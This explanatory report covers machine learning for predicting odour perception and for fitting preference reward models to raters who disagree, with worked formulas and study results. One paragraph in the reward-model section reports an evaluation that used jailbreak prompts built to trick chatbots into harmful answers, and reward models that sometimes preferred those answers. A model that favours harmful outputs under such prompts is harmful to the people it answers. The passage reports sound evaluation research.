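The result depends on how the developer measures the distance $D$. A purely structural measure treats close chemical relatives as redundant, although the triplets show that they can smell very different. Huang and Sun found that distances from general-purpose molecular models matched people's ratings only weakly and did not consistently improve on conventional chemical measures. The Principal Odor Map was trained on smell, but Lee and colleagues don't expect it to work well on chemical features missing from its training data. It seems sensible to choose some samples by distance on the map and others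 by structure.

Metabolic pathways may also be a useful way to group natural ingredients. In *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, Qian, Wei and colleagues (2023) counted the metabolic reactions that separate pairs of substances in living things. This count correlated at 0.93 with distance on the Principal Odor Map, and at 0.71 and 0.80 with two measures of structural difference. Molecules found in the same essential oil also tended to lie close together on the map. A perfumer working with plant extracts could therefore sample a few molecules from each metabolic pathway instead of many from one.

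Developers can also pick samples about which the model is uncertain. They train several versions, for example on different random parts of the data, and look for candidates whose predicted scores differ between versions. If five versions predict liking scores of 59, 60, 60, 60 and 61 for one molecule and 20, 45, 60, 75 and 90 for another, a rating of the second will probably improve the model more. Developers often train several versions anyway to average their predictions, so this adds little work.

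But models can agree and all be wrong. Some molecules come in two mirror-image forms that have the same atoms and bonds but may smell different. A network given only the atoms and bonds makes the same prediction for both, so training fifty versions would not reveal the error. Disagreement between models also differs from lasting disagreement between raters, which a developer can detect only with repeated ratings.

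The developer should also seek out molecules at the extremes of liking. If average liking followed a bell curve, only about 2.3% of molecules would lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, so a random set of 400 would contain about nine of them. A search for liked products will focus on that region, where the model has the least data. Pairs of mixtures that smell almost identical are also rare in a random sample.

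To fill the gap, the panel can rate molecules that the current model predicts people will love or hate, and some that perfumers already know are exceptional. Many of the predicted favourites will turn out to be ordinary, but their ratings will correct the model's overestimates, which a search would otherwise exploit.

Samples chosen in these ways distort estimates of the model's accuracy because they are unusually difficult or atypical in other ways. The 53% result of Lee and colleagues, for example, comes from molecules picked to be unlike the training set, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on an ordinary catalogue. The fragrance maker might choose 30 of its 100 molecules for spread, 30 for uncertainty and 20 for extremes, then pick the other 20 at random and use them only for testing. The exact split matters less than refitting the model and choosing again after each batch, because a sample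 that was informative at the start may be redundant later.

For photographs, the developer can use the same methods, with an image model to calculate the distances between pictures. A random sample from a photo-sharing site might contain hundreds of attractive sunsets and hardly any ugly pictures, so a reward model trained on it would learn little about what people dislike.

### What newer molecular models add

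Some recent models are trained on general chemistry first and then on smell. In *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) took Uni-Mol2, a network trained on the three-dimensional structures of many molecules, and trained it further on the catalogue data used for the Principal Odor Map. On molecules held back from training, the resulting model ranked a molecule with a given descriptor above one without it 89.9% of the time, against 89.4% for the Principal Odor Map. The confidence intervals overlap, and a version of Uni-Mol2 about twice as large did no better.

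The new model also did well on a different collection of descriptions. It scored 89.75% on 108 shared descriptors after Han and colleagues removed molecules that were in its training data. This suggests that it learned some patterns that hold beyond its training data, although the two collections may draw partly on the same expert sources.

Uni-Mol2's use of three-dimensional structure matters most for mirror-image molecules. In a test of 11 such pairs, an open-source copy of the Principal Odor Map gave both forms of each pair identical predictions, while Uni-Mol2 gave them different ones. But in the 34 cases where a descriptor applied to only one form, Uni-Mol2 favoured the correct form just 19 times. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about 30% of the time. The model can distinguish the two forms, but there is little sign that it can predict how they differ in smell. A developer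 who wants to use it for such molecules should have people rate both forms of many more pairs.

Other work changes the model's inputs or outputs. *SCENT* (2026) predicts odors from mass spectra, the patterns produced when an instrument breaks molecules into charged fragments. In principle, a spectrum could describe what is actually in a vial, including impurities. But the model's test on human ratings used spectra from a library, so it does not show whether the method works on contaminated samples. The spectra also contain no information about concentration.

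Concentration affects the strength and character of a smell, but the Principal Odor Map leaves it out. *Machine learning for smell* partly fills this gap with odor-strength data on more than 2,000 molecules, whereas earlier studies had covered fewer than 600 in total. A model trained on these data could help technicians dilute new samples to similar strengths before a panel compares them.

To cover more molecules, Mascart and colleagues collected written descriptions of 10,124 from three catalogues. Their model, CIRANO, generates a description from a molecule's structure. By their measure, its descriptions matched human ones about as well as two people's descriptions matched each other. They could measure agreement between people because 2,616 of the molecules appeared in more than one catalogue. A developer who combines data from several panels should likewise have every panel rate some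 of the same samples.

The collection is about twice the size of the one used to build the Principal Odor Map, but equals only about 2% of the 500,000 candidates. A fragrance maker can use any of these models to decide which molecules to buy and smell next, but will have to collect the liking scores itself.

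## Predicting how a mixture will be perceived

A fragrance maker who knows how much people like each ingredient still has to predict how they will perceive the mixture. Averaging the ingredients' scores works much better than adding them, because people don't perceive a mixture as the sum of its ingredients. However, researchers disagree about how reliable averaging is.

### Why the ingredients' scores do not add up

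Ethyl isobutyrate smells roughly of strawberry and ethyl maltol of caramel, but adults who smell them together in the right proportions smell pineapple. Thomas-Danguin, Sinding and colleagues (2014), in *The perception of odor objects in everyday life*, call this blending, because the odors merge into a new one. *OOPS, the Ontology for Odor Perceptual Space* describes another mixture that smells of pineapple, made from odorants that smell of strawberry, caramel and violet. In masking, one strong ingredient covers the others. In synergy, ingredients smell stronger together than their separate strengths would suggest.

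A mixture's smell depends on the proportions as well as the ingredients. In *Developmental Switch From Elemental to Configural Processing of Odor Mixtures in Humans*, the pineapple blend had about 43 parts of ethyl isobutyrate to one of ethyl maltol by weight. At about 232 to one, adults smell the two separately. A model that receives only a list of ingredients must make the same prediction for both recipes. A single molecule's smell can also change with concentration. Indole, which occurs in jasmine, smells floral when very dilute and fecal when concentrated, so a rating at one dilution may be useless at another.

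Some of these effects begin at the receptors. If a receptor can hold only one molecule at a time, odorants compete for it, and one that binds without activating it much will block the others. Let $x_i$ be the concentration of odorant $i$ divided by the concentration at which it has half its full effect, and let $e_i$ be how strongly it activates the receptor once bound. The response is then

$$F = F_{\max}\,\frac{\sum_i e_i x_i}{1+\sum_i x_i}$$

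Suppose odorant A has $e = 1$ and $x = 1$, so it produces 50% of the maximum response alone. Odorant B binds readily but activates weakly, with $e = 0.1$ and $x = 9$, and produces 9% alone. Together they produce 1.9/11, or 17%, whereas adding their separate responses would give 59%.

Xu and colleagues (2020) imaged thousands of smell neurons in mice and found that many responded more weakly or more strongly to a blend than their responses to its parts would suggest. Each of the eight odors tested activated some receptors and blocked others. Reddy and colleagues (2018) showed in a mathematical model that this interference keeps the overall response about the same size however many ingredients a mixture has.

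This may be because, when the receptor is crowded, $\sum_i x_i$ is much larger than 1 and the response approaches $F_{\max}\sum_i e_i x_i / \sum_i x_i$, a weighted average of the ingredients' effects. Competition is therefore compatible with averaging the effects, but not with adding them.

A blend also smells weaker than the sum of its parts. In *Use of a Modified Vector Model for Odor Intensity Prediction*, a panel rated four two-part mixtures of aromatic compounds, and the mixtures were about 0.66 times as strong as their parts' strengths added together. At that ratio, two ingredients that each rate 3 would produce a blend that rates about 4 instead of 6. In *A quantitative framework for predicting odor intensity across molecule and mixtures*, Pellegrino and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to each ingredient, showing how its perceived strength rises with concentration. Models that used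 the whole curves predicted the strength of mixtures better than models that added the parts' strengths or took the strongest one. To use this method, a fragrance maker would have to rate each ingredient at several dilutions.

Taste has similar interactions. Paul Breslin and Gary Beauchamp reported in 1997 that adding a sodium salt to a mixture of sugar and bitter urea made it taste less bitter and sweeter. The salt is not sweet itself, but it reduced the bitterness that had been suppressing the sweetness. A model that added up separate ratings for salt, sugar and urea would not predict this.

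In experiments by David Laing and colleagues, people could rarely identify more than about four components of a mixture, even after training, so raters can do little to explain a blend by naming its ingredients. A panel can report that a perfume with thirty ingredients smells slightly sour, but probably can't say which ingredient to remove.

Weiss and colleagues (2012) made mixtures from molecules of about equal strength, chosen to cover a wide range of structures. Mixtures with no ingredients in common smelled more alike as the number of ingredients rose, and at about 30 most had much the same smell, which the researchers called "olfactory white". Averaging predicts this result, because the average of 30 randomly chosen molecules varies only about $1/\sqrt{30}$, or 18%, as much as a single molecule. Perfumes with hundreds of ingredients don't smell this way because perfumers use very unequal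 amounts and choose ingredients that suit one another.

### From an angle to attention

Snitz, Yablonka and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure*, turned averaging into a model of similarity. They used software to calculate 1,433 structural measurements for each molecule and rescaled each measurement to run from 0 to 1. They then asked people to rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 64 mixtures, which had between 4 and 43 ingredients. Comparing mixtures molecule by molecule predicted the ratings poorly. It worked better to represent each mixture as a single vector, the average of its molecules' measurements, and to calculate the angle between the two vectors:

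$$\theta(A,B)=\arccos\frac{u_A\cdot u_B}{\lVert u_A\rVert\,\lVert u_B\rVert}, \qquad u_A=\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{i\in A} d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the vector of measurements for molecule $i$, and $n_A$ is the number of molecules in mixture A. For example, with three measurements instead of 1,433, if A contains two molecules with the values (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), its average is (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). If B's average is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6), the dot product of the two averages is 0.40, the product of their lengths is 0.56, and the angle between them is $\arccos(0.40/0.56)$, about 44 degrees. A smaller angle predicts a more similar smell.

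A single molecule with the values (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) would have an angle of zero with A, so the model predicts that the two smell the same. Ravia and colleagues (2020) refined the measure and used such predictions to create olfactory metamers, pairs of mixtures that smell alike but share no ingredients. The term comes from colour vision, where two physically different lights can look identical. Metamers would be useful to a perfumer who can no longer get an ingredient. They are also a demanding test, because a model that only counted shared ingredients would wrongly predict that they smell different.

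Closely imitating a smell with a mixture is still difficult. *Sensory Evaluation of a Receptor-Guided Mixture Designed to Approximate Methyl Eugenol* describes a mixture that was designed, using receptor responses, to smell like methyl eugenol. Raters arranged samples on a sheet so that similar ones lay close together. They placed the mixture away from the related compound eugenol and towards methyl eugenol, but the mixture and methyl eugenol did not coincide.

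A plain average has an obvious weakness, since each molecule contributes the same amount whatever else is in the vial. Tom and colleagues (2025), in *From Molecules to Mixtures*, tried to correct this with a neural network called POMMix. It takes each molecule's coordinates $z_i$ from the Principal Odor Map and revises them using an operation called attention:

$$h_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,Vz_j, \qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{m}}}$$

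The network calculates the vector $q_i$ from the coordinates of molecule $i$ and the vector $k_j$ from those of molecule $j$, both of length $m$. Together they determine how much molecule $j$ affects the revised description of molecule $i$. The network learns these calculations and the matrix $V$ during training. A fishy amine can therefore change how the network represents a jasmine molecule in the same mixture, which lets the network learn masking or synergy.

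The network then combines the revised descriptions into one vector per mixture. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *AROMMA*, which uses similar attention, that this step must not depend on the order in which the molecules are listed, because the molecules in a mixture have no order. POMMix compares the two mixtures' vectors with a measure based on the cosine of the angle between them, which is the same whichever mixture comes first.

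### Features that respect symmetry

POMMix clearly outperformed simpler models, but the comparison gave them a poor description of the data. Their input was a description of mixture A followed by one of mixture B, so they had to learn how the two differed. In November 2026, *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* tested giving a simpler model the differences directly.

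The model uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For every coordinate on the Principal Odor Map, the researchers calculated the mean, variance, maximum and minimum across a mixture's molecules. This gave each mixture a list of 784 numbers, $f_A$ or $f_B$. They then gave the trees three combinations of the two lists, calculated number by number:

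$$f_A+f_B, \qquad f_A\odot f_B, \qquad |f_A-f_B|$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that matching numbers are multiplied. The sum, product and absolute difference stay the same if A and B swap places, because $a+b=b+a$, $ab=ba$ and $|a-b|=|b-a|$. With the averages from the earlier example, the sums are (0.8, 0.8, 0.8), the products (0.12, 0.16, 0.12) and the absolute differences (0.4, 0, 0.4). A plain difference would be (0.4, 0, −0.4) in one order and (−0.4, 0, 0.4) in the other, so the model could give the same pair two different distances. Developers who use order-dependent features usually train the model on every pair in both orders and hope it learns to ignore the order.

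The researchers tested the models on 865 pairs from three earlier studies, training on 70% of them, using 10% to choose settings and testing on the rest:

| Model | Correlation with measured distance | Rank agreement (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Snitz's angle | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Boosted trees, mixtures described separately | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| POMMix | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Boosted trees, symmetric features | 0.79 | 0.54 |

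The last two differ in correlation by much less than the variation between test sets, and POMMix ranks pairs better. Overall, the two seem about equally good, and most of the earlier gap seems to have come from how the pair was described.

Absolute differences alone reached 0.77, and sums and products without them reached 0.74. The differences can be calculated from the sums and products, because $|a-b|=\sqrt{(a+b)^2-4ab}$, but a decision tree splits on one number at a time and would need many splits to approximate that formula. With only about 600 training pairs, it helps to give the tree the differences directly.

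The features also discard whether the same mixture is stronger on every coordinate. For example, (0.6, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6) are each stronger on one coordinate, while (0.6, 0.6) is stronger than (0.2, 0.2) on both, yet the two pairs have the same sums, products and absolute differences. Snitz's angle is 53 degrees for the first pair and zero for the second, so a developer could add it as a further symmetric feature to tell them apart.

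Han and colleagues used a similar method with their version of Uni-Mol2. They averaged the molecules' coordinates and trained simple models on the absolute or squared differences between mixtures. Across four datasets, the best correlation was 0.578, compared with 0.557 for an open-source copy of the Principal Odor Map. The copy did slightly better on the dataset of triangle tests from the trillion-smells experiment. Changing the molecular model made much less difference than changing the description of the pair did for the boosted trees, although the two studies used different tests.

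Neither result shows how well these models work on new ingredients. The boosted trees were tested on random splits, so molecules in the test pairs also appeared in the training pairs. Tom and colleagues tested POMMix on molecules that were not in its training data, but nobody has yet done the same for the symmetric features.

### The second DREAM challenge

An open competition gives a better comparison, because the competitors don't know the answers. *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the second DREAM challenge. The organisers collected 507 pairs of mixtures from the studies by Snitz, Ravia, Bushdid and their colleagues, covering 731 mixtures made from 168 molecules. They converted every measurement to a distance from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (as different as possible).

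Twenty-six teams spent about three months building models, which they could test up to three times a week on 46 leaderboard pairs. Nineteen teams then submitted predictions for another 46 pairs whose distances stayed hidden. Thirty-four people took the triangle tests used to measure these distances, giving 136 or 140 answers per pair. Every mixture had ten ingredients, and the mixtures in a pair shared none. The organisers had generated 16 of the pairs at random, designed 20 to smell alike and chosen 10 for their small Snitz angle.

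Four teams tied for first place. The organisers averaged these teams' predictions with those of two other strong teams, and this ensemble beat every individual model. Its predictions correlated with the measured distances at 0.57, with a typical error of 0.08. The correlation was lower within groups, at 0.45 for the random pairs and 0.38 for each of the designed groups. Some of the overall correlation therefore came from telling the groups apart, which is easier than ranking the pairs within a group.

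Satarifard and colleagues then made 50 new pairs, and 16 people rated their similarity in two sessions at least a day apart. They also built one ensemble from descriptor-based features only, such as the Principal Odor Map's predictions of "fruity" or "green", and another from everything else, mainly measurements of chemical structure:

| Ensemble | Correlation, 46 hidden pairs | Correlation, 50 new pairs |
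|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.57 | about 0.47 |
| Descriptor-based features only | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| No descriptor-based features | 0.41 | near chance |

With 46 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.57 is about 0.34 to 0.74, so the improvement to 0.61 could easily be due to chance. The large drop in performance without descriptor-based features is more convincing because it occurred in both tests, which used different people and different questions. No model matched the panel's consistency between sessions, which was a correlation of 0.74.

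All the models overestimated small distances and underestimated large ones. Satarifard and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which most distances lay between 0.5 and 0.8, because mixtures made at random are usually that far apart. More examples at the extremes would help, but some of this error is unavoidable, because a model that minimises squared error predicts values closer to the average when the answer is uncertain. If its predictions correlate with the true distances at 0.57, it will typically predict that a pair two standard deviations closer than average is only about $0.57^2 \times 2$, or 0.65, standard deviations closer.

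This is a serious problem for a fragrance maker who wants to copy an ingredient, because the task is to find very small distances. On the 20% of new pairs that people found most alike, the Principal Odor Map alone made smaller errors than the ensemble. The company could improve its model at these small distances by having the panel compare its jasmine blend with twenty slightly altered versions.

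### Whether mixing is the easy part

Because features learned from single molecules predict distances between mixtures so well, Satarifard and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is predicting how a molecule smells from its structure, and that predicting how a mixture smells from its molecules is comparatively easy. If so, a fragrance maker should spend its budget on describing ingredients and collect fewer ratings of blends.

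The challenge is weak evidence for this. A prediction could be wrong because of how the model describes the ingredients, combines them or compares the results. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these errors with their data, because nobody rated the ingredients and mixtures in the same experiment. D2Smell, one of the winning teams, also relied mostly on labels from a model trained on pairs of chemicals, so its descriptor-based features may already have included some effects of mixing.

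A more direct test starts from people's ratings of the ingredients. In *Predicting Odor Mixture Character from Chemical Structure* (Mainland, 2026), a trained panel described 144 odorants and 432 mixtures of them. Averaging the ingredients' profiles explained nearly all the mixtures, with errors close to the noise in the ratings. It worked equally well for mixtures that earlier researchers had said produced new smells. Mainland's group also used averaging to design imitations of 24 food aromas, and 18 came closer to the real aroma than published recipes based on chemical analysis. If the two methods were equally good, averaging would win 18 or more times in about 1% of such comparisons.

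Averaging can account for a smell of pineapple that neither ingredient has, because the panel used a list of descriptors, and "fruity" plus "sweet" describes pineapple fairly well. A person may notice a new smell that hardly changes the profile. Averaging also allows for some masking. If one ingredient scores 4 for jasmine and the other 0, the average is 2, so the second ingredient has halved the jasmine note.

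Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *olBlend*, found that averaging could be improved. Their model starts from the average predicted probability $\bar p_k$ that descriptor $k$ applies to the ingredients of a pair, then adds a correction $\delta_k$ learned from nearly 40,000 examples of labelled pairs:

$$\ln\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}=\ln\frac{\bar p_k}{1-\bar p_k}+\delta_k$$

If the average probability of "green" is 30%, a correction of 1 raises it to 54%. The corrected model had an 86.7% chance of ranking a pair with a given descriptor above one without it, compared with 82.8% for the average alone. When the researchers removed the average and used only the network to predict the descriptors, the figure fell to 56%, little better than guessing.

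Some of the improvement may come from correcting bad predictions for single molecules rather than from capturing interactions between ingredients. Jin and colleagues averaged a model's predictions for the ingredients, while Mainland averaged people's ratings. For the 14 of 74 descriptors that had no single-molecule predictions, the average gave every pair the same 50%, which probably lowered its score. The two results are therefore compatible, and Mainland's is better evidence about the effects of mixing.

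Both studies leave out much of what perfumers do. Jin and colleagues studied only pairs at fixed proportions. Most of the DREAM data come from mixtures whose ingredients had been diluted to about the same strength, which is when a plain average should work best. In a blend with one powerful ingredient and nine faint ones, a plain average gives the powerful one a tenth of the weight, even though it may be the only one people smell. The DREAM mixtures also drew on a small set of molecules, and Satarifard and colleagues say that performance on entirely new molecules remains an open question.

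For balanced blends of familiar ingredients, mixing looks like the easier part. For a perfume, it would be safer to weight each ingredient by its perceived strength, then learn a correction from ratings of real blends. *Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* (2026) weights ingredients by concentration in a model with a reported correlation of 0.931. The panel should rate some blends with very unequal proportions, because those are most likely to reveal where averaging fails.

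### Why words make good features

Features based on smell words predicted distances between mixtures much better than precise chemical measurements did, which is puzzling because people use those words so inconsistently.

Part of the explanation is that the challenge did not depend on any one person's choice of words. Training the Principal Odor Map on thousands of labelled molecules smooths out many individual inconsistencies. A label can also help without being accurate. If experts describe a group of molecules as "cognac" but most people would not, the label still indicates that the molecules smell alike. In one team's model, "cognac" was among the labels most strongly associated with small errors, while "violet" was associated with large ones. Satarifard and colleagues found no simple explanation for the pattern.

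For two of the four winning teams, the descriptor-based features included the Principal Odor Map's internal coordinates, which come from training on descriptors but don't correspond to particular ones. The ablation therefore compared features learned from human judgments of smell with features that mostly were not, and it does not show that descriptors are the best judgments to collect. A network trained on similarity ratings for as many molecules might have done as well or better, but nobody has collected that many.

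Much of the advantage is probably due to a shortage of data. A model cannot learn from 507 training pairs which of thousands of chemical measurements affect smell, whereas the descriptors already reflect most of that selection. The vocabulary may also be less arbitrary than it seems. *The language of smell unites people across linguistic boundaries* (Stockholm University, 2026) reports that speakers of different languages appear to share a basic way of describing smells.

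Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, went further and used verbal descriptions without any human raters. They took lists of the volatile molecules in 1,240 foods and drinks and asked a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, for ten adjectives describing how each food or drink smells. For roasted pistachio, the adjectives included "buttery", "earthy" and "toasted". They converted the adjectives to vectors and used the similarity of two foods' vectors as the target.

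The model learned a set of coordinates for each molecule and averaged them to represent a food. On foods held back from training, its predicted similarities correlated with the target at 0.55, compared with 0.29 for counting shared molecules and 0.37 for giving each shared molecule a learned weight. The correlation was 0.43 even for pairs of foods with no molecules in common, so the coordinates captured similarities between the roles of different molecules. Adding existing odor and chemical data on the molecules helped when the model had few foods to learn from, but not when it had the full training set, which fits the idea that such data are most valuable when ratings of mixtures are scarce.

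Nobody smelled the foods for this experiment, so the model may have learned what people write about the foods more than how the foods smell. The molecules predicted vectors made from the foods' names alone about as well as they predicted the smell adjectives. But the model seems to have learned something about odor, because molecules with similar learned coordinates also tended to have similar labels in the Goodscents and Leffingwell catalogues. The match was closer when the researchers had asked about smell or taste than when they used only the names.

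The lists also omit concentrations, so they give a faint trace the same weight as the main odorant. *Molecular Atlas of Key Food Odorants Reveals Mixture‐Level Organization* notes that foods contain more than 10,000 known volatile compounds, but that their aroma comes mostly from the much smaller number present above the concentration at which people can smell them. A fragrance maker, however, knows its own recipes exactly. It could first train a model on language-model descriptions, which are cheap to generate, then correct it with panel ratings of its blends.

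## Fitting a reward model to raters who disagree

The usual way to turn a fragrance maker's samples and ratings into a scoring function is to pool everyone's choices and fit the Bradley-Terry model as if one person had made them all. When tastes differ, the resulting model can rank a scent first even though people value another scent more on average.

### What pooled choices reward

Suppose 60% of people value a bold scent at +2 and 40% value it at −3, while everyone values a mild scent at +0.5. If each person picks the scent they value more, the bold one wins 60 to 40, and the fitted model scores it $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.41, above the mild one. But the bold scent's mean value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, below the mild scent's 0.5. Each choice counts once however strongly the person feels, so the data don't show how much the 40% dislike the bold scent.

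*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input. In this example it is the rater's group, but it could also be the season or how the rater understood the instructions. The paper proves that when there is hidden context and raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks items by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each item by its average chance of beating the others.

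This follows from how the fitting works. Apart from a small term that keeps the scores finite, the best fit makes each item's predicted wins equal its observed wins:

$$\sum_b \sigma(r_a-r_b)=\sum_b P(a\succ b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. An item that wins more often therefore needs a higher score, regardless of which raters chose it.

The Borda ranking of two scents also depends on which other scents are included. Suppose the company adds a faint scent that everyone values at 0. The bold scent beats it 60% of the time and the mild scent always beats it. Over both matchups, the bold scent wins 60% of its comparisons and the mild one 70%, so the mild scent now ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed.

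Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even unlimited data would not remove this dependence. They estimated how different political groups valued the possible answers to 1,519 survey questions, then varied how often each answer appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136. A perfumer who includes many dull samples in a test may therefore get a different winner from one who includes few.

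Pooling can be harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks items by their mean value if individual departures from the mean follow the same distribution for every item, as ordinary noise might. The ranking can be wrong when some scents divide people more than others. In general, no method can recover the ranking by mean value from anonymous comparisons alone.

Least-squares regression on ratings can recover the mean across raters, but only if they use the scale in the same way.

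### Predicting a spread of scores or a share of votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each item. In the simpler version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. When a rater prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a value. The method can use the same anonymous choices as ordinary fitting. It can infer a wide spread for the bold scent because that scent loses 40% of its comparisons even against a faint one.

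The bold scent's values have a standard deviation of 2.45. A normal distribution with this spread that exceeds 0.5 in 60% of comparisons must have a mean of about 1.1, so the model would still overestimate the true mean of 0. But it would estimate the bold scent's 10th percentile at about −2.0, and a developer who ranked scents by their 10th percentiles would pick the mild one. A second version of the model assigns a probability to each of a series of possible scores, so it can represent lopsided distributions.

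Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on chatbot responses that some raters had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Differences between responses explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores in the two models trained on only one kind of judgment, but 53% in a model trained on both. The lower figure revealed the mixture, even though the training data did not label which kind of judgment each rater had made.

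The team also used prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of the prompts. A model of the second kind did so for 13.4% when it ranked answers by their 1st percentile. It was less accurate on helpfulness, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

The predicted spread combines noise with lasting disagreement, because the choices are anonymous. Ranking by a low percentile therefore also penalises scents that people merely judge inconsistently. This ranking is a poor choice for a perfumer who wants a few devoted customers, because it would reject most of the scents those customers love.

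When people give ratings, a model can learn the distribution directly, including the spread it would miss if trained only on the mean. *On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) gives the example of a photograph that 24 people scored between 2.0 and 4.5, with a mean of 3.46.

Another option is to predict the share of raters who would choose one item over another. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained language models to do this with a squared-error score. If the true share is $p^*$, a prediction $p$ has an expected error of

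$$E[(p-y)^2]=(p-p^*)^2+p^*(1-p^*)$$

where $y$ is 1 or 0 depending on one rater's choice. Only the first term depends on the prediction, so the best prediction is the true share, even if each pair has a single label.

Li and colleagues compared two ways to allocate 50,000 labels. A model trained by reinforcement learning on 50,000 pairs with one label each had a mean squared error of 0.076. A model trained the ordinary way on 5,000 pairs with ten labels each had an error of 0.097. This suggests that labeling more pairs is better than labeling each pair more often, but the training methods also differed, so the allocation of labels may not explain the whole gap.

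The votes also came from a language model playing various personas, so they may be easier to predict than human choices. Even so, an error of 0.076 means predictions were typically off by about 28 percentage points. Random variation in the ten-vote shares used for testing accounts for at most 0.025 of the 0.076. Adjusting an untrained model's confidence with a single number had already reduced the error to 0.084.

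Even a perfect prediction of the share would put the bold scent ahead, 60 to 40. A fragrance maker might learn more by asking people whether they would accept each scent, since more than one can be acceptable.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, took this approach with chatbot answers on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three judged each answer. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers had majority support, so picking one winner would discard an answer that most of its judges accepted. *Hidden Consensus* attributes this to coherent cultural and practical perspectives. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted answers independently at random at that rate, the result would be about the same (80%). The figure therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but it is not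 evidence of distinct perspectives.

### Hidden types of rater

If a developer knows which choices came from the same person, it can look for groups with similar tastes. A latent-type model assumes that there are $K$ unobserved types of rater, each with its own scoring function $r_k$ and share of the population $\pi_k$. The probability of everything rater $i$ chose is then

$$P(\text{choices of } i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(a_{ij})-r_k(b_{ij})\big)$$

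where $a_{ij}$ is the item the rater chose in comparison $j$ and $b_{ij}$ is the one they rejected. Fitting usually alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation. The computer estimates how likely each rater is to belong to each type, then refits each type's scores with those probabilities as weights.

Suppose 60% of raters belong to a type that picks the bolder of two scents 70% of the time, and the rest pick it 30% of the time. After one bold choice, a rater has a 78% chance of belonging to the bold type. After six bold choices out of eight, the chance is 98%.

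A single choice from each rater can't identify the types of rater, because many combinations of types could produce the same totals. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes research showing that binary choices can mix the preferences of different groups in ways that can't be separated without further structure. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that richer answers are necessary, such as rankings of three items.

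Real tastes may also not form distinct types. Higashi found that raters' preferences for abstract or figurative art followed a continuous distribution with a single peak and no gap separating two groups. A simulation with a continuous spread of tastes reproduced the results, but one in which 10% of raters formed a separate group with reversed preferences did not. A two-type model of these people would split the distribution near its middle, so it could assign two raters with nearly identical tastes to different types.

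Grouping raters by demographics would not have helped either. The model's summary of a rater's judgments predicted their preference for abstract art well, but contained almost no information about their age, sex or interest in art. A perfumer who builds one model for men and another for women may therefore miss most of the differences in what people like.

### Learning one person's weights from a few ratings

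The simplest personal model gives each rater an offset for generosity and a multiplier for how much of the scale they use. This improves predictions of each person's ratings, but if the multiplier is positive, the model still predicts the same ranking for everyone. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) warns that such adjustments can raise correlations pooled across raters even if the model captures nothing about individual taste.

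To change the ranking, each person needs their own weights on the features of an item. One method, LoRe, learns a small set of shared scoring directions and gives each person a weight on each of them. As *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) explains, the chance that user $u$ prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P_u(a\succ b)=\sigma\big((\phi_a-\phi_b)^{\top} V w_u\big)$$

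Here $\phi$ is a list of numbers that describes an item, $V$ contains the shared directions, and $w_u$ contains the person's weights. If the list has 4,000 numbers and there are five directions, a new person needs five weights instead of 4,000.

Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026), in *Undertone*, use other raters to make an informed guess about a new one. They describe each picture with 391 numbers taken from existing image and language models, and estimate a set of weights for every earlier rater. The mean of those weights, $\mu$, represents average taste, and their covariance, $\Sigma$, records the ways in which people differ. With a new person's ratings $y$ of pictures $X$, and noise variance $v$, the estimate is

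$$\hat w=\left(\Sigma^{-1}+\frac{X^{\top}X}{v}\right)^{-1}\left(\Sigma^{-1}\mu+\frac{X^{\top}y}{v}\right)$$

With a single weight, the same calculation moves the estimate from the average toward the customer's own taste as ratings accumulate. Suppose people's weights on sweetness average +1 with a variance of 0.25, the noise variance is 1, and a new customer's ratings alone would give an estimate of −1. The estimate is +1 with no ratings, 0 after four equally informative ratings, and −0.5 after twelve.

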